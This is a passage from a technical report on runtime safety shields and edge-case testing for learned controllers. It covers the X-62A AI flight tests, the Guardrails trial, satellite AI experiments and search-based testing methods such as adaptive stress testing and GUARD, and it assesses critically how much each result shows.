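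Benjumea and colleagues state that their method does not verify sensor processing or the software that carries messages between programs. A correct decision to stop also does not guarantee that the robot stops in time. Even with no delay, a robot with the 5 m/s² brakes of the earlier example can stop within 5 cm only if it is moving slower than about 0.7 m/s.

### The layers around the shield in Have Leash

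The plan for Have Leash surrounds the shield with other safeguards. The wingman would be either the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, or a Learjet, and both aircraft can switch from experimental software to ordinary controls. The plan includes:

- **A reduced operating envelope.** The experiment uses only part of the range of speeds, angles and loads that the aircraft can withstand, which leaves room for a recovery.
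- **Safety trips.** A separate monitor sets these off, for example when the aircraft exceeds a limit on airspeed or on the angle at which the wing meets the air. They disengage the shield along with the network.
- **A safety pilot.** A pilot on board the wingman can take over at any time.
- **A virtual lead aircraft.** In early tests, the lead can be a simulator on the ground or a computer program that sends the wingman a false position report. The wingman then has nothing to hit.

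The test has several layers of protection, but only some of them guard against each hazard. The safety trips monitor the wingman's own motion and do not measure its distance from the lead, so they would not prevent a collision at an ordinary speed. Once the lead is a real aircraft, only the shield and the safety pilot guard against a collision, and only the pilot guards against jet wash.

To find out how the layers could fail, Hobbs and colleagues mapped the test as a control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part and what information comes back. The neural network sends its desired pitch, roll, yaw and speed to the shield, which sends a corrected command to a selector. The selector passes either this command or the safety pilot's to the aircraft. The monitor controls which command the selector uses, and the pilot can order a switch through the monitor. A ground station supervises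 the test and can stop it, as can the pilots of both aircraft.

The team then examined the signals in the diagram for unsafe control actions. A signal can be unsafe because it is missing, because it comes in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or because it lasts too long or not long enough. This method can find accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. Some of the results were:

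| Signal | How it could be unsafe | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Lead's position report | The position is wrong | Both aircraft check that the values are plausible, and the wingman follows a contingency plan if the error is too large |
| Lead's position report | The report does not arrive | The wingman follows a contingency plan once the lead's position is too uncertain |
| Shield's command | A fault leaves a dangerous command uncorrected | The shield sends an error signal, which switches control to the pilot |
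| Shield's command | The escape manoeuvre is too violent | The shield keeps within the limits of the aircraft and the pilot |
| New boundary for the test range | The wingman is already too close to turn away | The system checks the boundary before passing it to the shield, and alerts the pilot |

The diagram also shows that the network, the shield and the monitor all receive the same position reports from the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues list a loss of GPS among the events that could lead to a collision or take the wingman out of its airspace. The safety pilot has a separate source of information, the view out of the window, and the plan allows flights only in daylight and good visibility.

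Even the pilot's ability to catch the network's mistakes depends partly on how the network flies. Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman is supposed to stay at or below the lead's altitude so that the pilot can keep it in sight. This is a "soft" constraint, which the network learns in training but the shield does not enforce. If the network climbed too high, the pilot could lose sight of the lead. A violent turn could also make the pilot pass out, as happened to the student over Arizona.

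Extra layers can also interrupt the test, because a test point ends whenever a safety trip disengages the network. The shield therefore has to act some distance inside the limits that trigger the trips, and Hobbs and colleagues left open how large this buffer should be. A larger buffer means fewer lost test points but keeps the network further from the conditions testers want to study. In the analysis, lost data counts as an accident in its own right, partly because the crew would have to take the risk of flying again.

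The plan also includes flights in which a scripted controller replaces the network. Testers can then choose when to place demands on the shield, which makes it easier to gather evidence about the shield itself.

### When the shield cannot be sure of the state

Engineers can also design a shield to allow for errors in the state that it receives. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, did this for an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position on the taxiway from each image, and sometimes gets it wrong. Their method has three steps:

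1. They build a probabilistic shield with a fixed risk threshold $\lambda$, as if the position were known exactly.
2. They compare the network's estimates with the true positions for a set of images that it did not see in training. From the errors they work out how to replace each single estimate with a set of positions that contains the true one with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. Statisticians call this conformal prediction.
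3. The new shield permits an action only if the original shield would permit it in every position in the set.

The robot in the earlier example needs 13 m to continue at 10 m/s until the next check. If its best estimate of the distance is 13.5 m, an ordinary shield lets it continue. If the set of possible distances runs from 12.5 m to 14.5 m, the new shield blocks the action, because the robot might be only 12.5 m away. In the taxiing study, Scarbro and colleagues calculated that the aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe state with their shield than with one that assumed perfect perception.

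The guarantee covers only one action at a time and assumes perfect perception after that action. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the set may miss the true state in one observation out of 20, which could mean once every two seconds at ten checks a second. These misses matter mainly near the wall, since most would do no harm farther away.

Scarbro and colleagues do prove a bound for a whole run, but only for a shield with perfect perception. If the machine starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most

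$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n.$$

For $\lambda = 1\%$ and 100 steps, this is 63%, although the true risk may be much lower.

The shield is also more likely to run out of permitted actions when the set of possible states is large, since an action has to be acceptable in all of them. Scarbro and colleagues suggest treating the lack of a permitted action as a warning and returning control to a human, which is practical in a test with a safety pilot.

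A more serious difficulty for edge-case testing is that the $1-\alpha$ figure is guaranteed only if new images come from the same distribution as those used to calibrate the sets. If the calibration images were taken under grey skies, the figure is not guaranteed when the aircraft is tested in low sun. Testers could recalibrate with images taken in low sun, but only after they had recognized low sun as a potential problem.

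### What the aviation standard requires

For unmanned aircraft, an industry standard turns much of this into requirements. ASTM, an international standards organisation, first published F3269 in 2017. The current version is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It applies to aircraft that contain a "complex function", meaning software or hardware that has not gone through the usual aviation approval process, such as a neural network that flies the aircraft.

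The designer first has to work out where the shield can protect the aircraft. This takes two sets of operating points: $D_M$, where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and $D_R$, where at least one backup can keep the aircraft safe. The shield's coverage is the overlap,

$$D = D_M \cap D_R,$$

and the designer must ensure that the system operates only there. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, an account of the revision by engineers involved in it, say that a designer who finds a gap must either develop a new monitor or backup or forbid flight at those points. For testers this can be a severe restriction, because a gap may lie exactly where they expect to find edge cases.

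The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The shield must check incoming data for consistency, for instance by comparing independent measurements with a known model of how the aircraft behaves, and must calculate the data's accuracy and age. The backup must be ready when it is selected and may use only data that have passed these checks. The system must detect and handle failures in the shield's own parts.

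ASTM bases a shield's required reliability on a safety assessment of the particular aircraft rather than setting one failure rate for all shields. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the shield's components need the same level of assurance as the function they restrain would otherwise have needed, so a shield around safety-critical flight software has to meet the strictest level. The requirements don't limit how often testers may provoke the shield, so a test team has to work out the demand rate itself. The standard also leaves to separate work the integration of hardware and software, where many of the shared faults in memory, scheduling and power arise.

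## Shielded flight tests of AI pilots and spacecraft controllers

The best-known AI flights with such protection took place on the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 that the Have Leash planners also considered. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates the two-seat jet at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, and since a 2022 upgrade it can also take commands from AI software.

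### Safety trips on the X-62A

The Test Pilot School kept the safety trips that had protected the aircraft during experiments since the late 1990s, rather than designing a new safety system for AI. The trips monitor more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. After disengaging the experimental controller, the system stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. In their analysis of Have Leash, Hobbs and colleagues class the trips as a second, switching shield around the experimental shield.

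Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, has flown as a safety pilot with AI in control. He told The Air Current that after a trip, things still look bad for a moment and then slowly improve. He also said every AI flight test had been "low risk", which in flight testing means that a test point is no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

Gray's statement is a judgement about how the team planned and protected the tests. A few dozen flights are far too few to measure an accident rate, because F-16s rarely crash. The normal risk is not especially small, since F-16 pilots practise dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, told reporters dogfighting is inherently very dangerous and cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades.

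The safety trips also save time. In Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, an official explains that because the trips do not depend on the AI agent, researchers could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours without airworthiness problems.

### The DARPA dogfights

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used the X-62A for its Air Combat Evolution programme, which trained AI agents to dogfight. The agents first learned in billions of simulated engagements that did not include the aircraft's structural limits, so an agent could win with a manoeuvre that would have broken a real F-16. The developers added the limits before the first flights.

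In December 2022, the agents flew the real aircraft against simulated opponents, which removed the risk of hitting one. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. More flights followed, and in September 2023 an agent fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. This was the first such flight in the world, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

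Kohler reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In the dogfights, the AI began with defensive manoeuvres, then went on the offensive, and finally flew nose to nose with the other jet. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If this was their closing speed, as seems likely, they were just over a second from a collision, and a safety pilot who waited until then would have had almost no time to react.

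The team therefore needed limits that applied earlier. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, reports that an engagement was to be broken off if an aircraft dropped below 10,000 feet or the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other. It also reports that in early flights the pilots noticed the AI closing in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target, and the engineers added this to the training. Testers can thus learn about a dangerous tendency before it leads to an intervention.

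Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, DARPA's programme manager said they had not needed to take control from the AI in the run-up either, a period the magazine puts at 21 flights. So the pilots on board judged that the AI never created a situation that called for a takeover. Their judgement is useful evidence because they were experts who could see what the AI was doing and had every reason to intervene if it became unsafe.

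But a safety trip disengages the AI without anyone touching the switch, so a count of pilot takeovers omits automatic trips. Neither Kohler nor Air & Space Forces Magazine reports how many automatic trips there were. A safety pilot who trusts the trips may also wait longer before taking over. The switch could therefore have gone unused whether the AI stayed well within its limits or the trips stopped it repeatedly.

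DARPA reported in a video that there were no violations of the training rules, which set safety and ethical standards for pilots, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. This is stronger evidence than the unused switch because it concerns the aircraft's behaviour rather than a pilot's decision, but it does not settle the question either, since a trip might have prevented a violation.

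According to the same video, the aircraft's safety features let the team take "elevated technical risks". This is consistent with Gray's "low risk", because the software was more likely than usual to fail but the trips limited the harm a failure could do.

Even 21 flights without a takeover would be weak statistical evidence about a single agent. If the flights were independent and the software stayed the same, they would rule out only takeover rates above about 13% per flight. But the engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, so most flights tested different software. The trips made these rapid changes safe enough to fly, but the changes kept the team from building a long record for any one version.

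### AI flights in 2026

In Have Remy, which Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, an AI agent practised evading missiles at the limits of the X-62A's flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it may fly. Test Pilot School students helped design the scenario and flew more than 100 test points, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). The students also assessed new monitoring software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation.

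This comes closer to edge-case testing than ordinary manoeuvres do, but the trips still confine experiments to a reduced envelope. If an agent fails only outside that envelope but within the aircraft's full one, the trips would disengage it before the failure appeared.

Two more campaigns followed in April 2026. In the first, HAVE HEAT, the AI had to intercept a real T-38 jet using an infrared sensor on the X-62A. Earlier tests had given the AI simulated target data, which lack a real sensor's errors unless someone adds them. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. It also does not mention any safety trips or pilot takeovers. The public learned of the flights only on 4 August (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026).

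The second campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, included tests of improved safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. These rules would let a test team choose the limits for each flight, whereas the X-62A's trips protect the aircraft on every flight. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the aim of these tests but gives no results, so it is unclear how often the rules were triggered or whether they ever failed.

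### The Guardrails trial

In March 2026, Singletary and colleagues published a much more detailed account of a shield in flight. They had tested Guardrails, their blending shield, on the X-62A in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the tested controller and deliberately tried to break the limits, so the trial did not show how well the shield would work with an AI.

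Guardrails blended the pilot's pitch and roll commands with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever was shorter. Turning kept the aircraft away from a geofence, a virtual wall around the permitted airspace, and staying level kept it away from the floor and ceiling. To decide how much control to take, Guardrails predicted the aircraft's path with a simplified model that treated the jet as a single point and ignored wind.

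Guardrails enforced the limits on load factor more simply, by capping the pilot's command at the limit. Load factor is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight, and pilots feel it as g. Guardrails did not compute a safe set for this rule because, under the model's assumptions, the actual load factor would approach the commanded value without overshooting it.

The team completed all 14 planned test points. These were the main types:

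| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor from 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled back hard on the stick | The command stayed within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them by a fraction of a g |
| Floor at 18,700 ft and ceiling at 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bounced gently near the floor |
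| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed inside |
| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once with the nose about 5 degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one case over ten minutes | The aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor, with small load-factor overshoots |

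The load went slightly past the value that Guardrails commanded because the real system that moves the aircraft's control surfaces is more complicated than the shield's model of it. Singletary and colleagues suggest either setting the command limit a little inside the real one, or using a fuller model and treating the load as part of the aircraft's state. They count all 14 test points as successes, but some would be failures if testers treated 4 g as a strict limit.

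The bouncing near the floor had a different cause. As the pilot pushed down, Guardrails took more control and raised the nose. The margin then grew, so Guardrails returned control to the pilot, who pushed down again. A stronger backup manoeuvre or a sharper transition to the backup would have reduced the bouncing. The team rejected both because it wanted the pilot to keep some control at the boundary. In a test of an AI, engineers could easily mistake this bouncing for instability in the AI.

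Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the floor. An AI in the pilot's place would have lost some control well before reaching it, so testers would have seen less of what the AI did by itself near the floor. Tuning the shield to act later would help, but a sharper transition also leaves the controller with less authority close to the boundary.

In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which can lead to a stall. The shield's rules neither controlled nor limited airspeed. Singletary and colleagues propose preventing such losses by limiting pitch and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

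Even if the 14 test points were independent and all successful, they would rule out only a failure rate above about 19% per test point, at 95% confidence. The pilot attacked the limits more than once in some test points, so there were more than 14 demands. But all the demands came from one aircraft over two weeks and relied on the same model. An error in that model, like the one that caused the overshoots, could affect every test point, so repeating similar attacks adds less evidence than independent tests would.

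The trial was nevertheless well designed for collecting demands, because both the floor and the fence were virtual. If Guardrails had let the aircraft descend below 18,700 feet, the test would have failed, but the aircraft would still have been far above the ground.

An AI might send the shield more abrupt commands than a human pilot, who moves the stick fairly smoothly, because software can reverse a command from one instant to the next. The proof that Guardrails keeps the aircraft in the safe set assumes that the requested command does not jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. A neural network that outputs smoothly varying commands can satisfy this assumption, but a program that chooses between "turn left" and "turn right" may not, and the flights provide no evidence about such a program.

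### A neural network pointing a satellite

The spacecraft controller described at the start of the report was tested in orbit, but we can learn little about its shield from that case. Hobbs and colleagues used a neural network to point a sensor on a small satellite at a target. The network was supposed to keep the sensor within 30 degrees of the target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. It chose where the satellite should point, and the ordinary attitude-control system drove the motors.

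A shield that receives only the requested directions cannot directly limit torque or turning speed, and Hobbs and colleagues note that such shields tend to intervene earlier than necessary. A shield with access to the lower-level commands can make smaller corrections and enforce several limits at once.

The simulations before the flight included automated searches for conditions in which the network would fail. The team did not introduce faults, such as a broken sensor or motor, into the hardware tests, so these tests did not show how the network would respond to a fault.

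In orbit, the network first kept the sensor on its target. As the Sun's direction moved closer to the target, the network turned the sensor away and kept it outside the 45-degree zone. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the sensor was more than 30 degrees from the target, so the satellite no longer met its pointing requirement.

That may not have been a mistake. The sensor's angle from the Sun can't exceed its angle from the target plus the target's angle from the Sun. The sensor can therefore stay within 30 degrees of the target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun only if the target is at least 15 degrees from the Sun. When the target is closer to the Sun than that, no controller can meet both requirements, and giving up the target to protect the sensor is the right choice.

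The team also examined BetterNet, a watchdog that predicts whether the network will meet its requirements. BetterNet is a statistical model, which the team fitted to simulation data, that looks for patterns in the activity of the network's inner layers that tend to precede poor performance. A second score shows how far the current situation differs from the simulated ones. When the team applied BetterNet to the flight data, the network performance it predicted began to fall at about 900 seconds, some 350 seconds before the satellite missed its pointing requirement. The second score stayed low, so the situation was similar to the simulated ones.

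Such a warning could give testers almost six minutes to prepare a backup or start recording more data. But testers cannot tell from one event how often BetterNet would give a false alarm or miss a problem. This event was also an easier case than an unfamiliar edge case, because the simulations had contained similar situations.

Hobbs and colleagues leave a full analysis of the shield's performance to later work, so they do not report how often the shield changed a command or whether it prevented a violation. The network's commands turned the sensor away from the Sun, but the published flight results do not show whether the shield would have done so if the network had failed.

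### Stopping a run or correcting it

On 30 October 2025, another satellite, InnoCube, became the first to turn itself under the control of an AI that commanded its reaction wheels, which are spinning wheels that turn a satellite when their speed changes. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Safety Cage" that switches the AI off immediately if the satellite rotates faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. For the wheels' speed and torque, the system capped the commands and let the run continue.

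Before the first flight, the AI trained in a simulator with wheels that could reach 16,400 revolutions per minute. In orbit, two wheels were capped at 1,000 and the third at 500. The AI had never trained with these caps, yet it brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target in 114 seconds. The caps could have affected the entire run, so the result describes the AI and its caps together. By contrast, the rotation limit did not alter the AI's commands while the satellite rotated at less than 20 degrees per second.

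Stopping can waste a lot of test time. During InnoCube's early tests, the team could run the AI only while the satellite was in contact with the ground, for at most 12 minutes at a time. A shutdown in the second minute could have cost them most of the session. More generally, suppose a controller reaches a limit every $T$ minutes on average and the team needs $R$ minutes to set up the next run. The share of the time that produces data is

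$$\frac{T}{T+R}.$$

If the controller reaches a limit every two minutes and each restart takes four, the team collects data only a third of the time. The loss is greatest for tests near the limits, because the controller runs for the shortest time before reaching one. The ten-minute Guardrails run would have ended at the pilot's first successful attack if the only protection had been a switch that stopped the test.

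However, a longer run can be more dangerous. A safety trip normally has to work only once before the safety pilot takes over. A correcting shield leaves the tested controller in charge, so it may have to act again a few seconds later. In the altitude test, the AI pilot pushed against the altitude floor for almost a minute, and Guardrails had to work throughout.

The data after a correction are also harder to interpret. In the geofence test, the aircraft flew parallel to the fence while the pilot tried to roll into it. Without Guardrails, the aircraft would already have crossed the fence, so the pilot would never have faced that situation. A test of an AI can likewise produce many minutes of flight in situations that only the shield made possible. Data recorded before a stop show how the controller behaved under its own commands, provided no other layer changed them.

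Hobbs and colleagues describe an intermediate option, "reversionary" guardrails, which switch to another controller that can finish the mission. A satellite could then keep taking measurements instead of entering a safe mode that suspends its work. However, the test of the original controller still ends unless the shield later returns control to it.

When a correcting shield works inside the limits of safety trips, as planned for Have Leash, the buffer between the shield's limit and the trip's limit has to be larger than the shield's overshoot. Singletary and colleagues capped the load factor partly to avoid setting off the X-62A's trips. Suppose a shield caps the load at 4 g, the real load overshoots by 0.3 g, and a trip acts at 4.2 g. Every hard pull would end the run, even though the shield was working as designed. The team would have to lower the cap below 3.9 g or, if the aircraft and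 crew could safely take it, raise the trip above 4.3 g. Measuring overshoots in flight would help a team choose how large to make the buffer.

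## Finding edge cases near the limit of safe operation

In the Guardrails trial, a pilot decided how to try to breach each limit. This works when engineers already know which conditions are dangerous. But a learned controller may fail under a combination of conditions that no pilot would think to test. To find such combinations, testers run search programs in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time.

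### Boundary states

Testers learn most from states in which the controller's next action decides whether the system has an accident. Many states close to an accident are useless for testing because the controller can no longer prevent it. If the robot from the earlier example is 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s and has no room to swerve, it will crash whatever its controller does. At 40 m, almost any action is safe, so the most useful states lie between these two distances.

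Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, give these states an exact definition. They call a state bad if harm is certain to follow from it, whatever the controller does. A boundary state is not bad itself, but at least one action available there can lead to a bad state. If $B$ is the set of bad states, then $s$ is a boundary state when

$$s \notin B \quad\text{and}\quad P(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \ \text{ for some action } a \text{ and some } s' \in B.$$

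At 10 m/s, the robot is in a boundary state when the wall is between 12 m and about 14 m away. It can still stop if it brakes immediately, but not if it first accelerates for a tenth of a second.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, a boundary state may lie outside the safe set. In cell 4A of the earlier grid, for example, a gust can force the drone to crash, but the drone's choice still matters because only moving east makes a crash certain.

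### Taking a learned controller to the boundary

Tappler and colleagues find boundary states with a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before trying another. They then test the controller at those states:

1. From the starting state, the search program tries an action, then another from the resulting state, and so on.
2. When a path ends in harm, the program goes back to the last state with an untried action. If all the actions from a state fail, it abandons that state too and goes back further.
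3. The program stops when a path completes the task. This becomes the reference path.
4. The program records each state on the reference path where it had to abandon a branch. These are the boundary states.
5. For each one, the testers replay the recorded actions up to that state, then hand over to the tested controller. The controller fails the test if it causes harm within a fixed number of steps.

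The same action can have different results, so the program has to repeat it. The program needs 22 repetitions for a 90% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

The testers also hand over control at points on the reference path a few steps before and after each boundary state. This shows whether the controller avoids a danger early or only reacts at the last moment. In another set of tests, they go back $k$ steps from the boundary state and force every possible sequence of $k$ actions before handing over control. With five actions and $k = 2$, this gives 25 tests per boundary state.

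Tappler and colleagues tried the method on neural networks that had learned to play the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, each with a different set of moves. In tests that started exactly at the boundary states, the network with the fewest moves failed 10% of the time, and the one with the most moves failed about 38% of the time. Because these tests deliberately started in dangerous states, the rates don't measure how often the networks would fail in ordinary play. Starting slightly before or after the boundary exposed further failures. The networks did best at the early boundary states, which they had encountered most often in training.

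The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the networks took several days on a computer cluster. The tests also showed that a high score is an imperfect sign of safety. Networks with higher scores generally failed less often, but among those with little training, the safest had the lowest score.

### Failures away from the path

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that this method works only for controllers that choose their actions partly at random. This seems inconsistent with the work they criticise, which defines a controller as a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state. None of the five steps requires random choices. But a controller with a fixed rule might never enter some of these boundary states by itself, and a failure there would then matter only if something else,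 such as a gust, put it there.

Their other objections are stronger. The program must first find a path that completes the task, and it records only the boundary states on that path. A game where the player mostly runs to the right may offer few other paths, but a delivery robot could fail in a corridor that its path never enters. Tappler and colleagues generate many variations of the path, but they use them to test performance rather than safety. The search also takes much longer when there are many actions, because it may have to repeat each one many times in every state.

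Zolfagharian and colleagues built an alternative called STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to create new runs from old ones. It favours runs that earned a low reward, runs in which the controller had low confidence in its actions, and runs that a statistical model predicts are likely to fail. STARLA joins the beginning of one run to the end of another if the controller assigns each possible action nearly the same value in the two states where the runs meet. It also makes small changes to the controller's observations, such as adding simulated dust to a camera image. It then replays the promising runs and discards those that the controller would not produce.

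The team compared STARLA with random testing on two simple control problems, allowing both methods the same number of runs:

| Problem | Failures found by STARLA | Failures found at random |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Driving an underpowered car out of a valley | 466 | 390 |

The improvement was 32% on the first problem and 19.5% on the second, but failures were very common in both. Random testing found a failure in about a third of the pole-balancing runs, so the comparison is little evidence of how well STARLA would find a failure that occurs once in a million runs. Zolfagharian and colleagues did not compare STARLA with the method of Tappler and colleagues, and they note that random testing may do better when simulations are fast and simple.

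STARLA's results can also help testers explain failures. In one group of failures, the cart was near the right edge of its track while the pole leaned strongly to the right. The controller had to push the cart right to keep the pole upright, which sent the cart over the edge. The controller had made its mistake earlier, by letting the cart get into that position.

### Searching for likely accidents

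A team with time for only a dozen flights also needs to know which failures are likely. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

$$\max_{a_0, \dots, a_t} P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E,$$

where $E$ is the set of failures. Here the actions $a_0, \dots, a_t$ belong to the surroundings, not to the tested controller. They might be gusts, sensor errors or the steps of a pedestrian.

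*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how a learning program can search for likely failures. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the controller being tested responds. The simulator then returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether the system has failed. The program earns more reward for failures caused by likely disturbances, and it improves over many runs. It does not need any information about how the controller works.

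Suppose a drone crashes either after one gust that has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or after three independent gusts in a row that each have a probability of 1 in 20. The program should rank the single gust first, because the three gusts together have a probability of only 1 in 8,000, even though each is more common. This ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities that the testers supply, which may be little more than guesses for rare conditions.

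*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes using adaptive stress testing to find the most likely near-collisions for aircraft with a prototype collision-avoidance system. Such a system is a safety layer, as a shield is, so testers could use the same search to look for situations that a shield cannot handle. The paper also describes a differential version, which looks for situations where one system fails and another does not. Testers could use it to compare a controller with and without its shield and look for accidents that the shield causes.

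The most likely failure may still be a poor test. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same kinds of accident repeatedly and to produce accidents that no controller could have avoided. For example, a pedestrian might step out a metre in front of a fast car. The search found a wider range of failures when it included knowledge about driving.

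Early versions of the learning program used a tree search, but *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, finds failures that are more likely to occur, and does so with less effort. The approach is still in use, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) includes it among its methods for maritime systems.

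### Mapping where a controller passes and fails

Testers can describe a scenario with a few numbers, such as the speed of another car and how sharply it cuts in, and map which combinations the controller can handle. Unlike a list of failures, the map shows how far the conditions can change before the controller passes again. The line on this map between passing and failing conditions is specific to the controller being tested. It is different from a boundary state, which is a moment when one wrong action can make harm unavoidable for any controller.

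A grid of evenly spaced tests becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. With ten values for each of five parameters, it needs 100,000 tests. GUARD, which Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, instead fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the tests done so far. For any untested conditions $\theta$, the model predicts a safety measure, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. The prediction has a mean $\mu(\theta)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(\theta)$. If the controller passes when the measure is at least $\gamma$, then

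$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(\theta)-\gamma}{\sigma(\theta)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. GUARD labels the conditions "pass" or "fail" if the probability of that result reaches a chosen level, and "unknown" otherwise. After an initial round of exploration, it chooses the next test by maximising

$$\beta\,\sigma(\theta) - |\mu(\theta) - \gamma|.$$

The first term favours uncertain predictions, and the second favours predictions near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 1 m and $\beta = 0.5$. In one scenario the model predicts a distance of 4 m with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, and in another it predicts 1.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.6 m. The first prediction is less certain, but the car has about a 98% chance of passing. In the second scenario the chance is only 63%, so GUARD tests that one.

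Tu and colleagues evaluated GUARD on ten driving scenarios with five parameters each. After 1,000 tests per scenario, it had identified 59% of the failing conditions, while none of the five other methods identified more than 25%. About 6% of the conditions that GUARD labelled as passes were failures, compared with at least 16% for the others.

These results are much better than a grid's, but GUARD still missed about two-fifths of the failing conditions. The comparison may also have favoured GUARD because, to save computing time, the team ran the simulator on a fine grid and interpolated between the points. This smooths the results, and GUARD's model assumes smoothness. A controller that suddenly fails in a narrow range of conditions would be harder to map. GUARD also uses only one safety measure and cannot handle categories such as the type of vehicle.

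Engineers can also use such a map to design a safety layer. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) looks for combinations of driving conditions and perception errors that lie on the boundary between safe and hazardous behavior. An error such as mistaking an animal for a pedestrian may be safe because the car stops either way. Two linked searches, one for conditions and one for errors, found more distinct parts of the boundary than a single genetic algorithm or random search did. A safety monitor could then switch to a fallback when the car approaches that boundary.

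### Approaching the limit with real hardware

GUARD is free to choose a test that is likely to fail. A team with one aircraft needs a more cautious rule, and safe Bayesian optimisation provides one. It fits the same kind of statistical model to measurements from physical trials, but permits a trial only if even a pessimistic prediction is acceptable:

$$\mu(\theta) - \beta\,\sigma(\theta) \ge \gamma.$$

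The team starts with a few conditions it knows are safe. Each trial reduces the model's uncertainty about similar conditions, so the region the rule permits can grow.

Suppose a robot must stop at least 0.5 m short of a barrier, and $\beta = 2$. After some slow trials, the model predicts that from 7 m/s the robot will stop 2.0 m short, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The pessimistic prediction is 1.0 m, so the team can run the trial. At 8 m/s the model predicts 1.2 m, with a standard deviation of 0.6 m. The pessimistic prediction is 0 m, so the team can't run this trial yet. If the trial at 7 m/s goes as expected and reduces the standard deviation at 8 m/s to 0.3 m, the pessimistic prediction rises to 0.6 m and the team can run the faster trial. GUARD's rule would have chosen 8 m/s first, because that prediction was closer to the limit and less certain.

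Robotics researchers have used safe Bayesian optimisation to tune the flight controllers of real quadcopters. The method's safety depends on results changing gradually from one trial to the next. If the robot's camera worked at 7 m/s but missed the barrier at 8 m/s, the earlier trials would give no warning. The method also avoids failures by design, so it can't show how a controller fails.

A shield could protect the robot from such a surprise. Safe Bayesian optimisation would choose the trial, and the shield would check each action during it. But the team would have to treat runs with interventions separately. If the shield stopped the robot 2 m from the barrier and the team recorded the stop as the controller's, the model would recommend faster trials based on false data.

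### Scenarios written by language models

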